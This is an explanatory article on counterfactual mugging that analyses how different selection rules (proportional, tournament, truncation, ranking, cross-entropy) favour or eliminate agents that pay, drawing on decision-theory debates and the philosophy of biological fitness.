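# Sampled fitness and expected return when selecting agents for counterfactual mugging

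## Counterfactual mugging and two ways to score a policy

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. A predictor flips a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for some money and offers nothing in return. On heads, it gives the agent a larger sum, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Agents who would pay gain money on average, but any agent who is asked loses money by paying. Researchers disagree about whether a rational agent would pay.

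A separate question arises when the agents come out of a selection process, such as biological evolution or a computer program that copies high-scoring agents and deletes low-scoring ones. Nobody in such a process has to decide whether paying is rational. Agents that pay either spread or die out, depending on their scores. Those scores come from particular coin flips, while the case for paying rests on an average over both sides of the coin, and the two can point in opposite directions. (Biologists know a relative of this problem as the difference between realized and expected fitness.)

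### The problem and its payoffs

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, posed the problem with a fair coin, a request for $100 on tails and a reward of $10,000 on heads. The predictor, Omega, is honest and can work out what the agent would do if asked, even when it doesn't ask. If p is the probability of heads, B the reward and c the cost of paying, Nesov's version has p = 1/2, B = 10,000 and c = 100.

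| | Heads | Tails | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | +10,000 | −100 | +4,950 |
| Agent that would refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column averages the two payoffs, weighted by their probabilities before the flip, which gives 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = 4,950. In general, the average is pB − (1−p)c, which is positive whenever p exceeds c/(B + c). With Nesov's amounts, paying still gains a dollar on average if the coin lands heads only one time in a hundred.

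Nesov also ruled out the easy reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it could not have signed a contract penalizing refusal, and the deal is never repeated. Nesov added in a postscript that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so the agent cannot justify paying by assuming that a luckier version of it gets the $10,000.

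Omega therefore rewards a policy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defines a policy as a map from observations to actions. In counterfactual mugging, only the observation "the coin landed tails and Omega wants $100" calls for a decision, so there are two deterministic policies. A payer hands over c when Omega asks, and a refuser does not.

### Why an agent that updates refuses

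Most decision theories tell the agent to take account of what it has seen before it compares its options. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the calculation for causal decision theory, which ranks actions by their effects, as

E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]

This is the expected utility U of setting the decision D to the action d, given the observations. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has observed "tails", so the heads branch has probability zero. Paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent refuses. Evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of taking them would be, replaces the "do" with ordinary conditioning. The result is the same here, because once the agent has seen tails, its choice gives it no evidence about the $10,000.

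MacDermott and colleagues contrast this with

E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

where D̃ is the agent's decision rule and the observations have dropped out. Changing the rule changes what the agent does on tails and also what a predictor finds when it examines the rule. Both branches stay in the sum with their original weights, so the paying rule is worth 4,950 and the refusing rule 0. This is updateless evaluation: judging a policy by its expected return under the prior (the probabilities before the flip), even after the coin's result is known.

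The LessWrong reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes causal and evidential decision theory as dynamically inconsistent on this problem, meaning that an agent following either would agree to the deal beforehand but refuse to pay when Omega turns up.

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a procedure that removes the inconsistency, later called updateless decision theory. Dai imagines an agent with source code S that receives an input X, covering all its memories and sensory data, and must produce an output. The agent cares about how a set of programs runs. Each program describes a way the world might be, and some call S as a subroutine. For each possible output, the agent works out how all the programs would run if S returned that output on X, then picks the output with the highest expected utility across all the programs. It does not discard the programs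 that conflict with X and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, written as a few lines of code. (In the code Omega asks on heads, but this description follows Nesov's version, where it asks on tails.) The agent starts with a balance of 100. In the tails branch, the program calls S and subtracts 100 if S returns "pay". In the heads branch, it calls Omega's prediction function, which takes S as an input, and adds 10,000 if the prediction is "pay". An agent that pays ends with 0 or 10,100, an average of 5,050. An agent that refuses ends with 100 either way. The difference is 4,950, the same as Nesov's. In 2010 Dai revised the theory so that it optimizes the whole map from inputs to outputs at once, but the change makes no difference here because only one input calls for a choice.

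*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from July 2009, traces the weights of one half to the agent's state of knowledge before Omega reported the flip. The dispute about paying is largely about whether the agent should still act on that earlier state of knowledge. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it should, because an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, but not the reverse. They conclude that policy selection does better wherever the two differ. This argument is sound if "better" means higher expected return before the observation, but an agent that has already seen tails can reply that it rejects that standard.

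In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a predictor has put a million dollars in one box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone. A second box holds a thousand dollars, and the agent can see the contents of both. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra thousand dollars, though he accepts that people who take both mostly leave poorer than people who don't. On his view, how well a pattern of behavior does is no measure of whether it is rational. A selection process cannot settle whether he is right, but it copies agents according to how well their patterns of behavior do, which is what Schwarz considers irrelevant to rationality.

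The same problem can arise without a benefactor who hands out money. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they call equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability q that the card is high, and Alice loses q² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on every high draw and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob stays at one half and she loses 25 cents each time. Keeping a low card hidden corresponds to paying on tails, because it costs her 25 cents in that round and the benefit comes in rounds where she draws a high card.

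### A selection loop with a predictor

Now take away the deliberating agent and let selection choose between the two policies. The simplest version of such a loop runs as follows.

1. Begin with a population of N agents. A fraction x of them, the payer share, are payers, and the others are refusers.
2. Flip a coin with probability p of heads. Each agent may get its own flip, or one flip may apply to everybody.
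3. On heads, the predictor examines or simulates each policy to find out what it would do if asked on tails, and it credits B to each payer. On tails, the predictor makes its request, and each payer loses c. Refusers get 0 in both cases.
4. After n episodes per agent, average each agent's gains and losses and add a baseline w, the fitness that every agent has regardless of the mugging. The result is the agent's sampled fitness.
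5. Copy the agents, giving more copies to those with higher scores. Let a few copies vary at random, so that a payer sometimes has a refuser as offspring and the other way round. Then go back to step 2 with the new population.

The predictor in step 3 is fairly ordinary when the agents are software, though it would be far-fetched if they were human. MacDermott and colleagues note that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or oracle-like predictors, whereas other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's source code or weights. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) restates counterfactual mugging with a predictor that queries the agent's source code, a cost of $1 and a reward of $10. In a loop that runs on one computer, the predictor can call the policy with the input "tails, please pay" and read the output.

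The agents in the loop don't need a view about decision theory. An agent that pays after computing expected returns over both branches gets the same score as a lookup table with the word "pay" in one cell. Nesov's condition that the deal never recurs can also hold, in a sense, because with n = 1 each agent faces the predictor exactly once. The repetition happens across agents and generations.

In such a loop, the disposition to pay earns its reward only in heads episodes, when no agent pays anything. The predictor checks the policy's tails entry and credits the reward, and the episode ends without the agent acting on that entry. In tails episodes, an agent with this disposition does act on it and always loses c. If the loop instead scored individual actions by what followed them, every instance of paying would score −100 and every refusal would score 0, however many episodes the loop ran,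 and paying would disappear. The reward can count in favor of the disposition only if the loop scores and copies the whole policy, including the tails entry, whether or not the agent has ever used that entry.

In this respect the loop resembles a designer choosing which agent to build. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a causal decision theorist, who gives in to a certain kind of blackmail when it happens, would prefer to build agents that don't, because the choice of design comes before the blackmailer's prediction. By the same reasoning, someone building an agent before Omega's flip would build one that pays. Unlike the loop, which has only a list of scores, the designer knows the odds and the stakes and can calculate the expected return.

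### What the scores contain

With Nesov's stakes and one episode per agent, each entry on that list, before the baseline is applied, is +10,000, −100 or 0. No episode produces 4,950, which is the payer policy's expected return under the prior. Dai's agent takes its weights of one half from its prior, but the loop weights the outcomes by how often heads actually comes up, and in a limited number of flips that frequency can be far from one half. If the coin is a logical or mathematical fact instead of a physical toss, the result may not vary between episodes at all.

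The question is when selection on sampled fitness produces the same population as selection on expected return. Nesov's stakes are an easy test because a single win covers a hundred losses. An illustrative set of stakes, the narrow stakes, shows the difficulty more clearly: a fair coin, a reward of 110, a cost of 100 and a baseline of 1,000. The payer's expected gain is 1/2 × 110 − 1/2 × 100 = 5.

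| Symbol | Meaning | Nesov's stakes | Narrow stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | probability of heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | reward to a payer on heads | 10,000 | 110 |
| c | cost to a payer on tails | 100 | 100 |
| w | baseline fitness | not specified | 1,000 |
| x | payer share of the population | varies | varies |
| N | number of agents | varies | varies |
| n | episodes per agent | varies | varies |

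The baseline matters because many selection rules only work with scores above zero. It also determines the mugging's relative effect on an agent's score. For example, a gain of 5 on a baseline of 1,000 is an advantage of half a percent.

With the narrow stakes, even the expected gain depends on a very accurate predictor. Dai noted that the agent has to judge how accurate Omega's prediction is. If the predictor classifies each policy correctly with probability a, payers miss some rewards and refusers collect some by mistake, so the payer's expected advantage becomes p(2a − 1)B − (1−p)c. This is positive with Nesov's stakes even if the predictor is right only 51% of the time, but with the narrow stakes the predictor must be right more than 95.4% of the time.

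Whether paying has the higher expected return also depends on who else is in the environment. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If all other encounters are with Omega, paying has the higher expected return with Nesov's stakes as long as fewer than about 33% of encounters are with No-mega. With the narrow stakes, and a No-mega who gives 110, the limit is about 4.3%. A human reader of the puzzle has to estimate how likely each being is, but in a selection loop, whoever builds the environment sets the proportion. The simplest case has a perfect predictor and no No-mega.

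In that simplest case with the narrow stakes, after one episode each refuser scores 1,000 and each payer scores either 1,110 or 900, with an expected score of 1,005. Both of the payer's possible scores are 105 away from that expectation, which is 21 times the advantage of 5 that selection would have to detect. With Nesov's stakes, the payer's scores are 5,050 away from their expectation and the advantage is 4,950, so the two are nearly equal. The probability that a payer scores below a refuser after one flip is one half in both cases, because it depends on the coin and not on the size of the reward.

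## Realized success and expected success

In biology, realized fitness is the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, and expected fitness is the average of the numbers it could leave, weighted by their probabilities. In a selection loop, scores take the place of offspring. An agent's realized fitness is its sampled fitness, such as a payer's score after one flip. Its expected fitness is w + pB − (1−p)c for a payer and w for a refuser.

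| Narrow stakes, one flip | Realized fitness | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Payer, heads | 1,110 | 1,005 |
| Payer, tails | 900 | 1,005 |
| Refuser, heads | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refuser, tails | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If both agents meet tails, the payer has lower realized fitness than the refuser but higher expected fitness. A loop that copies agents by realized fitness will therefore copy the refuser.

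### Identical twins with unequal luck

Philosophers of biology often separate realized success from expected success with an example that Michael Scriven published in 1959. Identical twins live in the same surroundings. A bomb or a falling tree (lightning in later versions) kills one before it has children, and the other survives and reproduces. In the usual argument, as Sober (2019) reconstructs it in *Fitness and the Twins*, the twins have equal fitness but unequal reproductive success, so fitness cannot be the same thing as reproductive success.

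Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, proposed the propensity interpretation, which instead defines fitness as a probabilistic ability to survive and reproduce. A fair coin has the same tendency to land heads as tails however a particular toss turns out, and the twins likewise had the same ability whatever happened to them. This definition also avoids circularity, because if "fitter" just meant "left more offspring", saying that payers spread because they were fitter would not explain why they spread.

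Two payers with the same code, one whose coin lands heads and one whose coin lands tails, are twins in Scriven's sense. On the propensity interpretation they are equally fit, and both are fitter than a refuser, even though the payer whose coin landed tails finished 100 points behind the refuser.

Sober accepts the conclusion of the twins argument but doubts its first premise. The twins have equal fitness only if they live in the same environment, and he thinks there is no uniquely correct answer to whether they do. Even two people standing shoulder to shoulder may differ slightly in their chance of being struck by lightning.

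The coin raises the same difficulty more sharply. If the environment is "a mugging with a fair coin", both payers have an expected fitness of 1,005. If it is "a mugging in which the coin landed tails", every payer has an expected fitness of 900 and every refuser 1,000. Choosing between these descriptions means choosing whether to evaluate a policy before or after updating on the flip, and the concept of a propensity doesn't determine which is right. The claim that payers are "really" fitter therefore assumes that policies should be evaluated before updating.

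Sober himself proposes assigning fitness to traits rather than to individual organisms. An organism lives once, and estimating its fitness from that one life is like estimating a coin's bias from a single toss. A trait usually has many bearers, so biologists can average over them. This works even if the bearers differ in other ways, just as tossing a thousand differently biased coins once each gives a good estimate of their average bias. In the selection loop, the policy is the trait. One payer's score is weak evidence about the fitness of paying, but the average over many payers can be good evidence, even if they also differ at other tasks that affect their scores.

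Software offers two more ways to find an agent's expected return, both of which Sober considers mostly impractical for organisms. He grants that cloning an organism many times and rearing the clones in identical environments would reveal its fitness. For agents, copying and rerunning are routine. He also notes that someone can judge a coin fair by inspecting the coin and how it is tossed, without tossing it. Whoever writes the loop can similarly read p, B and c from the code.

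Discarding results that came from luck would leave nothing to select on. Sober points out that if the twin killed by lightning was unlucky, the surviving twin was lucky that it missed, and a biologist who excluded every life that luck affected would have no data. The same is true of payers that face the predictor once, because the coin affected all their scores.

### Selection, drift and the limits of the mean

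Biologists distinguish selection, which is change that comes from differences in fitness, from drift, which is change that comes from chance. Many philosophers describe selection as discriminate sampling and drift as indiscriminate sampling. Lightning is the standard example of indiscriminate sampling, because an organism's traits do not affect whether it is struck.

Tails differs somewhat from lightning because, when a payer and a refuser both get tails, only the payer loses anything, and it loses because it pays. The sampling therefore discriminates against payers among agents that got tails and in their favor among agents that got heads. Chance affects how many payers end up in each group.

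Suppose ten payers get separate flips at the narrow stakes, and four land heads. Their average payoff is (4 × 110 − 6 × 100)/10 = −16, so they average 984 and fall behind the refusers at 1,000. With five heads they would have averaged 1,005. The shortfall of 16 combines an expected advantage of 5, which is selection, with a loss of 21 from getting one head fewer than expected, which is drift. Sober notes that the sampling definition, taken strictly, does not allow a trait to undergo selection and drift at the same time and place, and does not mention population size. But the ten payers undergo selection and drift together, and the size of the group matters, since with a thousand payers one head fewer than expected would lower the average by only 0.21.

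This bookkeeping assumes that the mean is the right measure of fitness. *Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober 2001) recounts how Beatty, who had helped to introduce the propensity interpretation, criticized it ten years later with Susan Finsen. They asked, among other things, why fitness should cover a single generation. In the theory of sex ratios, for instance, biologists need the expected number of grandchildren, because parents with the same number of children can have different numbers of grandchildren. The other main objection is that two types with the same mean number of offspring can differ in how well they spread, because one has a higher variance. The biologist John Gillespie worked out corrections for this in the 1970s.

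Variance counts against payers in particular, since refusers' returns don't vary. In an extreme case, a payer might lose its entire baseline on tails. A lineage of one payer would then end at the first tails, no matter how high the reward on heads made its expected return.

Millstein, in *Probability in Biology*, defends the propensity interpretation against these objections by describing fitness with whole distributions of offspring instead of a single number. Each distribution is for a particular environment and population over a specified number of generations. For the mugging, this means considering both of a payer's possible scores, the number of agents, and how long the loop runs. A policy can have the higher expected return under the prior and still be unlikely to take over a given population.

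### The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument

Someone who thinks agents should pay might still cite a prosperous population of payers as evidence that paying is rational. Decision theorists have long debated a similar argument about Newcomb's problem. In the standard version of the problem, the agent cannot see whether the predictor has put a million dollars in the first box. The argument is named after the philosopher David Lewis's 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?", though Lewis did not accept it. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price set it out in 2012 roughly as follows:

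1. People who take one box end up richer, on average, than people who take both.
2. Everyone can know this in advance.
3. So taking one box foreseeably does better.
4. So causal decision theory, which recommends taking both, recommends the option that foreseeably does worse.

Lewis replied that people who take both boxes never had a choice about the million, because the predictor reserved it for people who take one. When the opaque box was full, people who took one box got $1,000,000 and people who took both got $1,001,000. When it was empty, people who took one box got nothing and people who took both got $1,000. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in both cases, and people who take one box are richer on average only because more of them found the opaque box full.

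In counterfactual mugging at Nesov's stakes, payers are richer on average and among people who met heads, but among people who met tails, every payer is exactly $100 poorer than every refuser. A refuser needs to know how the coin landed, whereas a defender of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem doesn't need to know what the opaque box contains. The refuser does know, because Omega makes its request only after tails.

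A refuser who has seen tails can therefore use the same taunt against those who paid. After tails, everyone who refused is richer than everyone who paid, and luck creates no exceptions. LessWrong's reference entry *Counterfactual Mugging* notes that the slogan "rationalists should win", which people often use to defend taking one box, could be read as advice to keep the $100.

In 2008, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius described a case that helps test whether to compare agents by realized or expected success. The Yankees win 90% of their baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before choosing, the bettor learns from an infallible source whether the bet will win. An evidential decision theorist who hears "you will win" bets on the Red Sox to win $2 rather than $1. If told "you will lose", they still bet on the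 Red Sox, to lose $1 rather than $2. These bettors lose an average of 70 cents per game, while people who always bet on the Yankees gain an average of 70 cents. Arntzenius concluded that evidential decision theorists face a "Why ain'cha rich?" argument of their own.

Ahmed and Price answered that his example was subtly incoherent and that he had averaged over the wrong population. The bettor already knows whether the bet will win, and among bettors given the same news, those who back the Red Sox do better.

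If they are right, wealth comparisons should cover only people with the same information. In Newcomb's problem, nobody has seen inside the first box, so the comparison covers everybody, and taking one box does better. In counterfactual mugging, refusing does better, because the agent has seen tails and is compared only with others who saw tails. Evidential decision theory also recommends these choices. A defender of paying has to reject the restriction and average over people who saw heads as well. Comparing wealth can't justify that step by itself, because the dispute is over whose wealth to count.

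### Reasons to pay after seeing tails

One defense of paying is that a record from the tails side leaves out the reward. Payers in that record lose $100 each whether the reward on heads is $110, $10,000 or nothing, and whether heads is likely or rare, so nobody could use the record to tell a good policy from a bad one. This is a good objection to anyone who infers a policy's expected return from tails alone. It doesn't answer a refuser who accepts that paying has an expected return of $4,950 but denies that this matters once the coin has landed.

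Another defense appeals to what the agent would have promised beforehand. According to the reference entry *Counterfactual Mugging*, people generally agree that an agent who can commit in advance should do so, and they disagree only about agents who did not. A commenter on Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* tried to extend the agreement to those agents by imagining that Omega apologizes for not handing over $10,000, because it had simulated a request for $100 and seen a refusal. The commenter argued that anyone who heard this would wish to be the sort of person who pays, which means paying when asked. A skeptic replied that the two scenarios are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed, and that paying now does not raise the chance of getting $10,000 later.

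Another commenter on the same post replaced Omega with a neighbor. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery, one of which must win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you for $100, and it loses. Do you pay him back? One reader said yes, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Others noted that you want to stay friends with Bob and have him do such favors again. It was also unclear whether Bob would have kept a winning ticket from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Without those features, the case is equivalent to Omega's and no longer has an easy answer.

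In December 2019, Chris Leong asked on LessWrong why an agent should pay if it had made no commitment. Leong leaned towards paying but found the usual reasons inadequate. Repeating that a refuser would have missed $10,000 on heads does not help, because the agent can accept this and call it irrelevant. The comparison with Newcomb's problem does not help either, because an agent there who acts as if it had committed to taking one box finds that it was in effect committed all along, and is glad of it. An agent asked for $100 after tails would like to find that it was not committed, and it can bring this about by refusing.

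One respondent defended the argument from commitment on the grounds that people think about such problems in advance to guide later choices. From that standpoint, the respondent argued, a decision procedure is defective if an agent using it would want to bind itself to pay but would then refuse. The respondent also called the opposing view circular, because an agent that judges its decision procedure by expected value in each later situation will approve of whatever procedure already uses that standard. An agent that judges by its present expectations will choose to be updateless from then on.

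Leong agreed about future muggings but saw a difficulty with the one already under way. The respondent conceded that no agent starts out perfect, so an agent may refuse some muggings before it settles on paying. From outside, this looks like a finite number of mistakes followed by learning. An agent clearly should not refuse forever. Refusing seems sensible if the mugging depends on the first digit of pi, which the agent already knows. For the fifth digit, whether to refuse depends on the agent's prior.

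Leong answered that if an agent faces only one mugging, permission to refuse a finite number is permission not to pay. This seems right but incomplete. The respondent replied that a truly isolated agent, with no experience to learn from, could reasonably do anything. But evolution or a designer shaped real agents, and the respondent saw no difference in principle between that shaping and thinking ahead.

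This last point describes a selection loop fairly well, but the loop also exposes a weakness in the claim about finite mistakes. With one episode per agent, no individual learns from its refusals. Only the population can learn, and only while it still contains payers or produces new ones by random variation. An early run of tails can remove all the payers, and then the finite number of refusals has a lasting effect.

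Leong also objected to the claim that paying does better on average. The average includes worlds the agent knows it is not in, so using it to show that those worlds should count assumes the conclusion. The respondent answered that people discussing the problem in advance are not yet in either branch, and that the problem as stated includes both. Leong replied that an agent can also imagine being mugged right now, with no time to prepare. They didn't resolve this, and it is hard to see how they could have, since they disagreed about the moment from which to judge the decision.

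Leong ended up relying on a different argument for considering counterfactuals, based on a symmetric game that another LessWrong user had also devised. The reference entry *Counterfactual Mugging* describes this game, called the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays finishes with $9,900 on either side, while an agent that never pays gets nothing, so considering the counterfactual makes the agent richer in the outcome that actually occurs.

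A critic pointed out that this doesn't carry over to the original problem. An agent that expects to act the same way on both sides can pay for selfish reasons, because its payment is evidence that it will receive the $10,000. In the original, the benefit of paying goes entirely to the branch that did not happen. Leong conceded that the symmetric game does not commit anyone to paying in the original, but maintained that the game still refutes the rule of considering only branches consistent with what one knows.

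Working out all four policies shows what selection would make of the symmetric game.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on both sides | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Pays on heads only | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Pays on tails only | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Never pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One flip is enough to rank the agents correctly if the population contains only agents that always pay and agents that never pay, but the ranking can be wrong if some agents pay on one side only. On tails, agents that pay only on heads beat agents that always pay, 10,000 to 9,900. So even a game designed to reward consistent payers in every branch may not give the best policy the highest score.

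### What a score estimates

A payer's sampled fitness is an estimate of its expected fitness. If heads comes up with the prior probability p, the mean payoff from a single flip is the policy's expected return, and averaging over n episodes leaves that mean unchanged. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole procedure it is neither too high nor too low on average.

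It can also be very noisy. The payoffs on heads and tails are B + c apart, so the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, is

(B + c) × √(p(1−p)/n)

for n independent flips. For one flip at the narrow stakes, it is 105. Averaging over a thousand payers with one flip each reduces it to about 3.3, which is less than the expected advantage of 5. Sober gives the matching figure for coins: the proportion of heads in a thousand single tosses has a standard deviation of at most 0.016.

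More flips reduce noise but do not correct bias, which a selection loop can easily acquire. If a programmer keeps only the episodes in which payers hand over money, for example, the estimate of their expected return has no noise but is too low by p(B + c), which is 105 at the narrow stakes and 5,050 at Nesov's.

A coin that doesn't match the prior causes a similar error. If the loop produces heads with frequency q instead of p, a payer's average score approaches w + qB − (1−q)c. At the narrow stakes, payers lose their advantage once q falls below about 47.6%, so a slightly faulty random number generator could reverse which agents selection favors.

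Choosing agents by their scores biases the estimate of their expected score, even with a fair coin and complete records. After one flip per agent in a mixed population, the highest scorers are all payers whose coin landed heads. They score 1,110, which is 105 more than their expected score on the next flip. If these agents are copied and a separate coin is flipped for each copy, about half of the copies will score 900.

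## How scores are turned into survival

After one flip per agent, a mixed population contains three groups, and the payers are split between the top and the bottom.

| Group | Share of population | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Payers, heads | xp | w + B |
| Refusers | 1 − x | w |
| Payers, tails | x(1−p) | w − c |

Whether paying spreads depends on how many copies each group gets. To isolate the effect of the selection rule, we assume a very large population in which every agent has its own coin and plays one episode. The fraction of payers who get heads is then almost exactly p, although which ones do is random. The payer shares that follow are calculated from these assumptions, not measured in an experiment.

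### Copying in proportion to score

Under proportional selection, an agent's expected number of copies is its score divided by the population's average score. Adding up the copies of lucky and unlucky payers gives the payer share in the next generation:

x′ = x(w + pB − (1−p)c) / (w + x(pB − (1−p)c))

The bracketed term in the numerator is the payer's expected fitness, so the share of payers rises when the expected return is positive and falls when it is negative.

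With Nesov's stakes, a fair coin and a baseline of 1,000, payers average 5,950 and refusers score 1,000. If half the population pays, payers make up 5,950/6,950, or about 86%, of the next generation. An individual payer's result still depends heavily on the coin. On average, a payer that got heads leaves 3.17 copies and one that got tails leaves 0.26, slightly fewer than the 0.29 a refuser leaves.

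Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* solves the equation for proportional selection over many generations. (Genetic algorithms are programs that evolve a population of candidate solutions.) After t generations, each class's share is proportional to its starting share times its fitness to the power t. Goldberg and Deb assumed that all members of a class have the same fixed score. This isn't true of payers, but in a very large population the class average can be used instead. With Nesov's stakes, the ratio of payers to refusers grows 5.95-fold per generation, and the payer share passes 97% after two generations and 99% after three. With the narrow stakes, the ratio grows by half a percent per generation, and payers need 441 generations to get from 50% to 90%.

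A higher baseline slows this down without changing its direction. If w were 100,000, Nesov's stakes would raise the payer share from 50% to only 51.2% in the first generation.

A low baseline causes a different problem, because no agent can leave a negative number of copies. Suppose the baseline w is 10, the cost is 100 and the reward is 90, so paying has an expected return of −5. A payer scores 100 on heads and −90 on tails. If the programmer replaces negative scores with zero, the payer's loss on tails shrinks from 100 to 10, while the gain on heads stays at 90. Payers then average 50 against the refusers' 10, and a losing policy takes over the population.

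### Rules that use only the order of scores

Many selection rules ask only which agents scored higher. In a two-agent tournament, the program draws two agents at random, copies the one with the higher score and repeats this until the new population is full. A payer that meets a refuser wins on heads and loses on tails, so it wins with probability p. When two agents of the same kind meet, the winner is of that kind too. Therefore

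x′ = x + x(1−x)(2p − 1)

Neither B nor c appears in this equation. With a fair coin, the payer share stays the same whether the reward is $110, $10,000 or a billion dollars. If the coin lands heads 40% of the time, paying has an expected return of $3,940 at Nesov's stakes, but tournaments reduce the payer share from 50% to 45% in one generation and eventually to zero. Tournaments can also favor paying when it loses money on average. With heads at 60%, payers spread even if they risk $100 to win $1.

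Larger tournaments favor payers. If the program draws k agents and copies the best one, a single payer with heads beats any number of refusers, so rare payers spread whenever p is above 1/k. With four agents per tournament and a 30% chance of heads, payers increase when they are rare and decrease when they are common. Their share settles at about 45%, again regardless of the stakes.

Truncation selection keeps the top fraction s of the population, deletes the rest and copies the survivors equally. Payers with heads survive first, then refusers, then payers with tails. When s lies between xp and 1 − x(1−p), all the lucky payers survive, some or all of the refusers survive, and no unlucky payer does. The new payer share is then

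x′ = xp/s

which is larger than x only if s is below p.

In a population with 20% payers and a fair coin, lucky payers make up 10% of the population. If the top quarter survives, the payer share becomes 0.1/0.25 = 40%. It rises to 80% after a second round, and after a third all survivors are lucky payers. If the top 80% survives instead, with the same coin, stakes and agents, the payer share falls to 0.1/0.8 = 12.5% and keeps shrinking by three eighths per generation. The condition also holds outside the range of the formula, because only payers survive when s is below xp, and every refuser but not every payer survives when s is above 1 − x(1−p).

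Rank selection gives every agent some credit, but in the same population it gives payers no average advantage over refusers. It ranks agents from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best and gives tied agents their average position. Unlucky payers occupy the bottom tenth and average 0.05, refusers average 0.5, and lucky payers average 0.95. Payers as a group therefore average 0.5, the same as refusers. For any payer share and any stakes, the payers' average rank minus the refusers' is p − 1/2.

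Copying agents in proportion to this rank gives the same equation as the two-agent tournament. Goldberg and Deb proved more generally that linear ranking and two-agent tournaments perform identically in expectation. They also explained that programmers like both methods because they keep selection pressure steady, whereas proportional selection weakens as the scores in a population become similar. They do this by ignoring how large the differences between scores are, but in counterfactual mugging the case for paying depends on the size of those differences.

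| Selection rule | Payers spread when | Fair coin, Nesov's stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | pB > (1−p)c | payers spread |
| Two-agent tournament | p > 1/2 | no change |
| Linear ranking | p > 1/2 | no change |
| Truncation | p > s | depends on s |

### Why linear rules preserve the expectation

Let g(z) be the number of copies that an agent with score z receives, up to a factor that is the same for everyone. Payers receive p·g(w + B) + (1−p)·g(w − c) on average, and refusers receive g(w). If g is a straight line, g(z) = a + bz with b positive, the payers' average becomes

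a + b(w + pB − (1−p)c)

The average number of copies per agent is the same linear function of a policy's expected fitness, so the policy with the higher expected return gets more copies per agent. This requires the score to be unbiased and the constants a and b to be the same for every agent, regardless of its luck. Proportional selection meets the second condition here because the average score of a very large population doesn't depend on any one agent's coin flip.

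If g is curved, the spread of a policy's scores matters as well as their mean. A curve that bends upwards favors policies with more widely spread scores. Goldberg and Deb mention that some programmers raise scores to a power to make a genetic algorithm converge faster. If scores were squared at the narrow stakes, payers would become more common with any reward above about 91, although paying loses money on average unless the reward exceeds 100. A curve that bends downwards penalizes spread. If copies were proportional to the logarithm of the score, payers at the narrow stakes would average 6.9073 against the refusers' 6.9078 and would slowly disappear, despite their expected gain of 5.

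Truncation makes survival a step function of score, so a policy's chance of surviving depends on how often it clears the threshold and not on how far above it scores. If each policy gets the same score in every episode, ranking policies by score still ranks them by expected return. Averaging scores over several episodes brings a noisy problem closer to that case.

### Choosing the best samples

The cross-entropy method, a common search technique in control problems, works much like truncation. It samples candidate solutions from a probability distribution, keeps the top-scoring fraction, refits the distribution to those candidates and repeats. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) showed in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that when evaluations are noisy, this method optimizes a quantile of the scores instead of their expected value.

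For the mugging, the relevant quantile is the highest score that a policy reaches in at least a fraction s of episodes. With a fair coin, a payer scores w + B in half its episodes and w − c in the other half. Its quantile is w + B when s is 25%, which beats the refuser's w, but falls to w − c when s is 80%, which doesn't. This agrees with the worked example of truncation. Goschin and colleagues also proposed Proportional CE, a variant that effectively optimizes the expected value, and found that it could improve solutions in noisy test environments.

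*Cross-Entropy method* (Dambreville, 2018) gives a small example of the failure. One option always returns 1. The other is a gamble that returns 2 or −2 with equal probability, so it averages zero. The algorithm draws 100 samples, half of them gambles at first, and keeps the best ten. About 25 gambles return 2, so all ten samples it keeps are gambles, and the algorithm settles on the gamble.

Dambreville then tested a remedy on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with 100 options, 100 possible states of the world and payoffs between 0 and 1. The standard method reached 93.9% of the best possible expected payoff on average. Weighting every sample by its raw score, which is the same as proportional selection, reached 99.1%. Estimating each option's expected payoff over 100 sampled states gave about the same result, 99%. Raw-score weighting worked without adjustment because all the payoffs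 were positive. The gamble with a payoff of −2 would first need a baseline.

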